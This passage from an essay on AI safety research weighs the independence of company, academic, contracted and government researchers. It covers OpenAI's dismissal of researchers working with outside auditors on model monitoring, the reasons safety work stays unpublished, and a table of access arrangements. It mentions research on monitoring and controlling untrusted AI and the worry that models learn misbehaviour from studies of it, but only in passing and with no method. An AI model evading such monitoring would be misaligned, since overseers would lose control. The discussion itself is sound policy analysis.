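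Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

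In the letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR and other outside auditors, or limiting what the auditors could see. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

The public statements don't show which account is right. A company that gives an auditor confidential information needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break those rules with good intentions. The dismissals could have been justified if OpenAI's evidence is sound, even though the researchers were doing valuable work. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished them for doing a task it had assigned.

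Neither version shows that OpenAI forbade a research topic. The dispute is about how the three handled information, and OpenAI itself had commissioned the investigation they worked on. But the case shows how much a safety researcher's real authority depends on employment. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He could then no longer use OpenAI's models and data, even for research he had been free to do the day before.

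The effect on colleagues may also outlast the dispute. The three said current employees were afraid to speak up. They have a grievance, but such fear could arise even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Employees who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke may avoid outside auditors altogether. OpenAI could reduce that risk by explaining more clearly what staff may share, even if it can't discuss the cases themselves.

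### Safety work that stays private

AI companies routinely leave some safety work unpublished. French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work "isn't published" and that the company should release more of it. His comment covers everyday work such as building abuse filters, much of which nobody would submit to a journal. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk.

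*On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that most unpublished work probably goes unpublished because researchers lack time or the results are incremental. Writing a good paper can take weeks that a team would rather spend on the next model. An improvement to a filter may be useful but too specific to one company's software to interest anyone else.

Publishing other results could do harm. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help people misuse a model that is already on sale, and a method for understanding models might also help a competitor build a more capable one. Some researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from studies of models that did, which would be a reason to keep those studies out of training data, but not necessarily to keep them from other researchers.

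The essay also lists reasons that serve the company more than the public. A company might want to be the only one able to meet a future regulation, or to advertise itself as the safest. It might not want to reveal a safety method it considers too expensive to use, or to draw attention to a problem it hasn't solved.

Some testimony supports this last reason. The former policy researcher said it was much harder at OpenAI to publish work on a problem without also publishing a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao reported no such pressure, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring it and that an average colleague could have a different experience. These few accounts can show that resistance happened, but not how common it was.

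These explanations predict different gaps in the published record. Companies that are short of time would leave out minor work on every subject. Companies that fear misuse would hold back mainly attacks and methods that make models more capable, and would be willing to share them privately with other developers. Companies that fear embarrassment would publish solved problems and keep unsolved ones to themselves. An auditor with a list of all finished projects could check which pattern fits, and a confidentiality agreement could protect the dangerous details.

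Secrecy hinders outside research even when the reason for it is good. Suppose a company discovers that a popular safety test doesn't work and keeps this private for six months. If four outside groups each spend three months discovering the same thing, they lose a year of work between them. Outsiders can also leave an obvious problem unstudied because they wrongly assume that companies are already working on it.

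Companies have a way to share some of this work without publishing it. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover ways of fixing these problems, and outside researchers don't benefit from the exchange.

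### Whether to work inside or outside

Access to unreleased models is a good reason to do safety research in a company. Researchers there can find and fix faults before a model's release, and can often see training data and internal records that outsiders can't. But companies can also give outsiders access, as OpenAI did with METR, and many questions don't require the newest model. For example, an online demonstration of a recent Anthropic interpretability method uses a freely available model from Alibaba.

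Companies have far more computing power than universities, but their safety researchers can use only what the company allots to the safety team. The Superalignment team complained of a shortage even though it worked at one of the best-equipped companies in the world. Computing power is therefore a weaker reason to do safety research at a company than it seems. For cheap experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, a modest grant might be enough.

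Researchers inside a company can also change its products, and perhaps the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of this argument a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises standards for its competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei argues that such strategies are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". As evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety, Amodei cites its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for a Californian safety law when AI regulation was unpopular.

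Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had listed decisions that suggested the opposite, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a revised safety policy that dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on the company's own initiative, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but defended the policy change as necessary flexibility.

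In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but interprets the company's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then using its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month. If so, a study that needs six months of work on the new model would not fit into the pause.

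Listing good and bad decisions can't settle this argument, because nobody can observe what competitors would have done if Anthropic had stayed small. The case for an individual researcher's work is also separate from the case for the company. A researcher might make a dangerous product much safer even if the world would be better off without the company, or might work at an admirable company on something that makes little difference.

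Outside organisations offer more independence. An evaluator with no shares in a company has no investment to lose by reporting that the company's model is unsafe, whereas employees are often paid partly in shares. But outside organisations also depend on funders, and a nonprofit that needs a company's permission to test its next model has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Mixed funding helps only if no single funder could close the organisation by withdrawing its support.

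Academics can usually publish without asking an employer, and they can work on subjects that companies ignore. Outsiders were studying control of untrusted AI before any of the three leading companies published on it. The counterargument is that companies took up the subject soon afterwards and had much better access to the systems that needed controlling. Both arguments can be right, since research may depend on outsiders to start it and on companies to apply it.

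Once researchers join a company, it is harder for them to regain the freedom to criticise. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry. Employees may also adopt their colleagues' views more through daily contact than through good arguments. But staff know things that outside critics can only guess. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, could test a pessimistic argument about alignment on 19 named readers, most of them colleagues, before publishing it.

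### Arrangements that combine access with independence

Several arrangements are meant to give researchers access to a company's models without employing them. The table shows a typical version of each, though individual agreements differ. The last row covers researchers with a protected budget, who are company employees and are included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Problem | Method | Resources | Publication | Can the company withdraw? |
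|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External access programme | Outside researcher | Outside researcher, within the access given | Company provides the model; others pay the researcher | Outside researcher | Yes, by ending access or retiring the model |
| Fellowship | Fellow and mentor, in areas the company chooses | Fellow and mentor | Company | Fellow and mentor, within company rules | Yes, by not running another round |
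| Contracted evaluator | Company and evaluator | Evaluator, within the access given | Company provides access; a fee or donors pay the staff | Set by the agreement | Yes, by ending or not renewing the agreement |
| Government institute | Institute | Institute | Taxpayers, with early models from companies | Institute, within secrecy rules | It can end voluntary access, but not the institute's funding |
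| Protected research budget | Research team | Research team | Company, in an amount fixed in advance | Company, unless it has given up the right | Yes, unless someone else controls the money |

Researchers in an access programme have the most freedom but usually the least access. A professor with free credits for a company's model can ask it anything within the usage rules, but usually can't examine its internal workings or training data. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests giving academics and nonprofits fuller access under confidentiality agreements. They could then study more, but the company would gain some power over what they publish.

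Fellowships bring outsiders much closer to a company's own research. Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow at Anthropic, improved one of the interpretability team's tools (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). The original tool reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its work, using an average over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde's version groups similar patterns of activity, makes a separate calculation for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

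Ayonrinde led the project, and Anthropic released the code publicly. But the fellow was improving a method that the mentor's team had invented. This is a sensible way to learn, but it is unlikely to uncover problems that the team has overlooked. Chen and colleagues' work on automated researchers also came from the fellowship and addresses another question of obvious interest to the company.

A contracted evaluator can be more critical, because a favourable report is worth little if everyone knows the evaluator had to write one. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But a company that dislikes a report doesn't have to suppress it. It can choose another evaluator or offer less access next time. This would be harder if the company committed in advance to several evaluations and gave the evaluator the right to publish after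 a fixed delay.

Government institutes don't need company money. The UK's AI Security Institute chooses its own research and pays its own staff, although OpenAI has contributed to a fund the institute created for outside alignment research. But the institute relies on companies to let it test models before release, and a company could stop cooperating. A law could make access compulsory, but the government would then have more say over what the institute studied. Government priorities can also change quickly, as they did for American misinformation research in 2025.

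How well a budget is protected depends on the arrangement behind it. The Superalignment team was promised a percentage of computing power, but it had no contract, no outside body to enforce the promise and no agreed way to measure the percentage. A company could instead give money to an independent fund. Anthropic counts a recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund among its costly decisions. Shares owned by a fund with its own trustees are much harder to take back than promised computing power, though the trustees may have priorities other than safety research.

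An independent fund for safety research would not guarantee researchers access to a company's unreleased models. If a company gave $100 million to a fund that spent 5 percent a year, the fund could pay for $5 million of research every year, whatever the company thought of the results. But researchers would still need the company's permission to study each new model before its release, so the company would continue to control what they could see.
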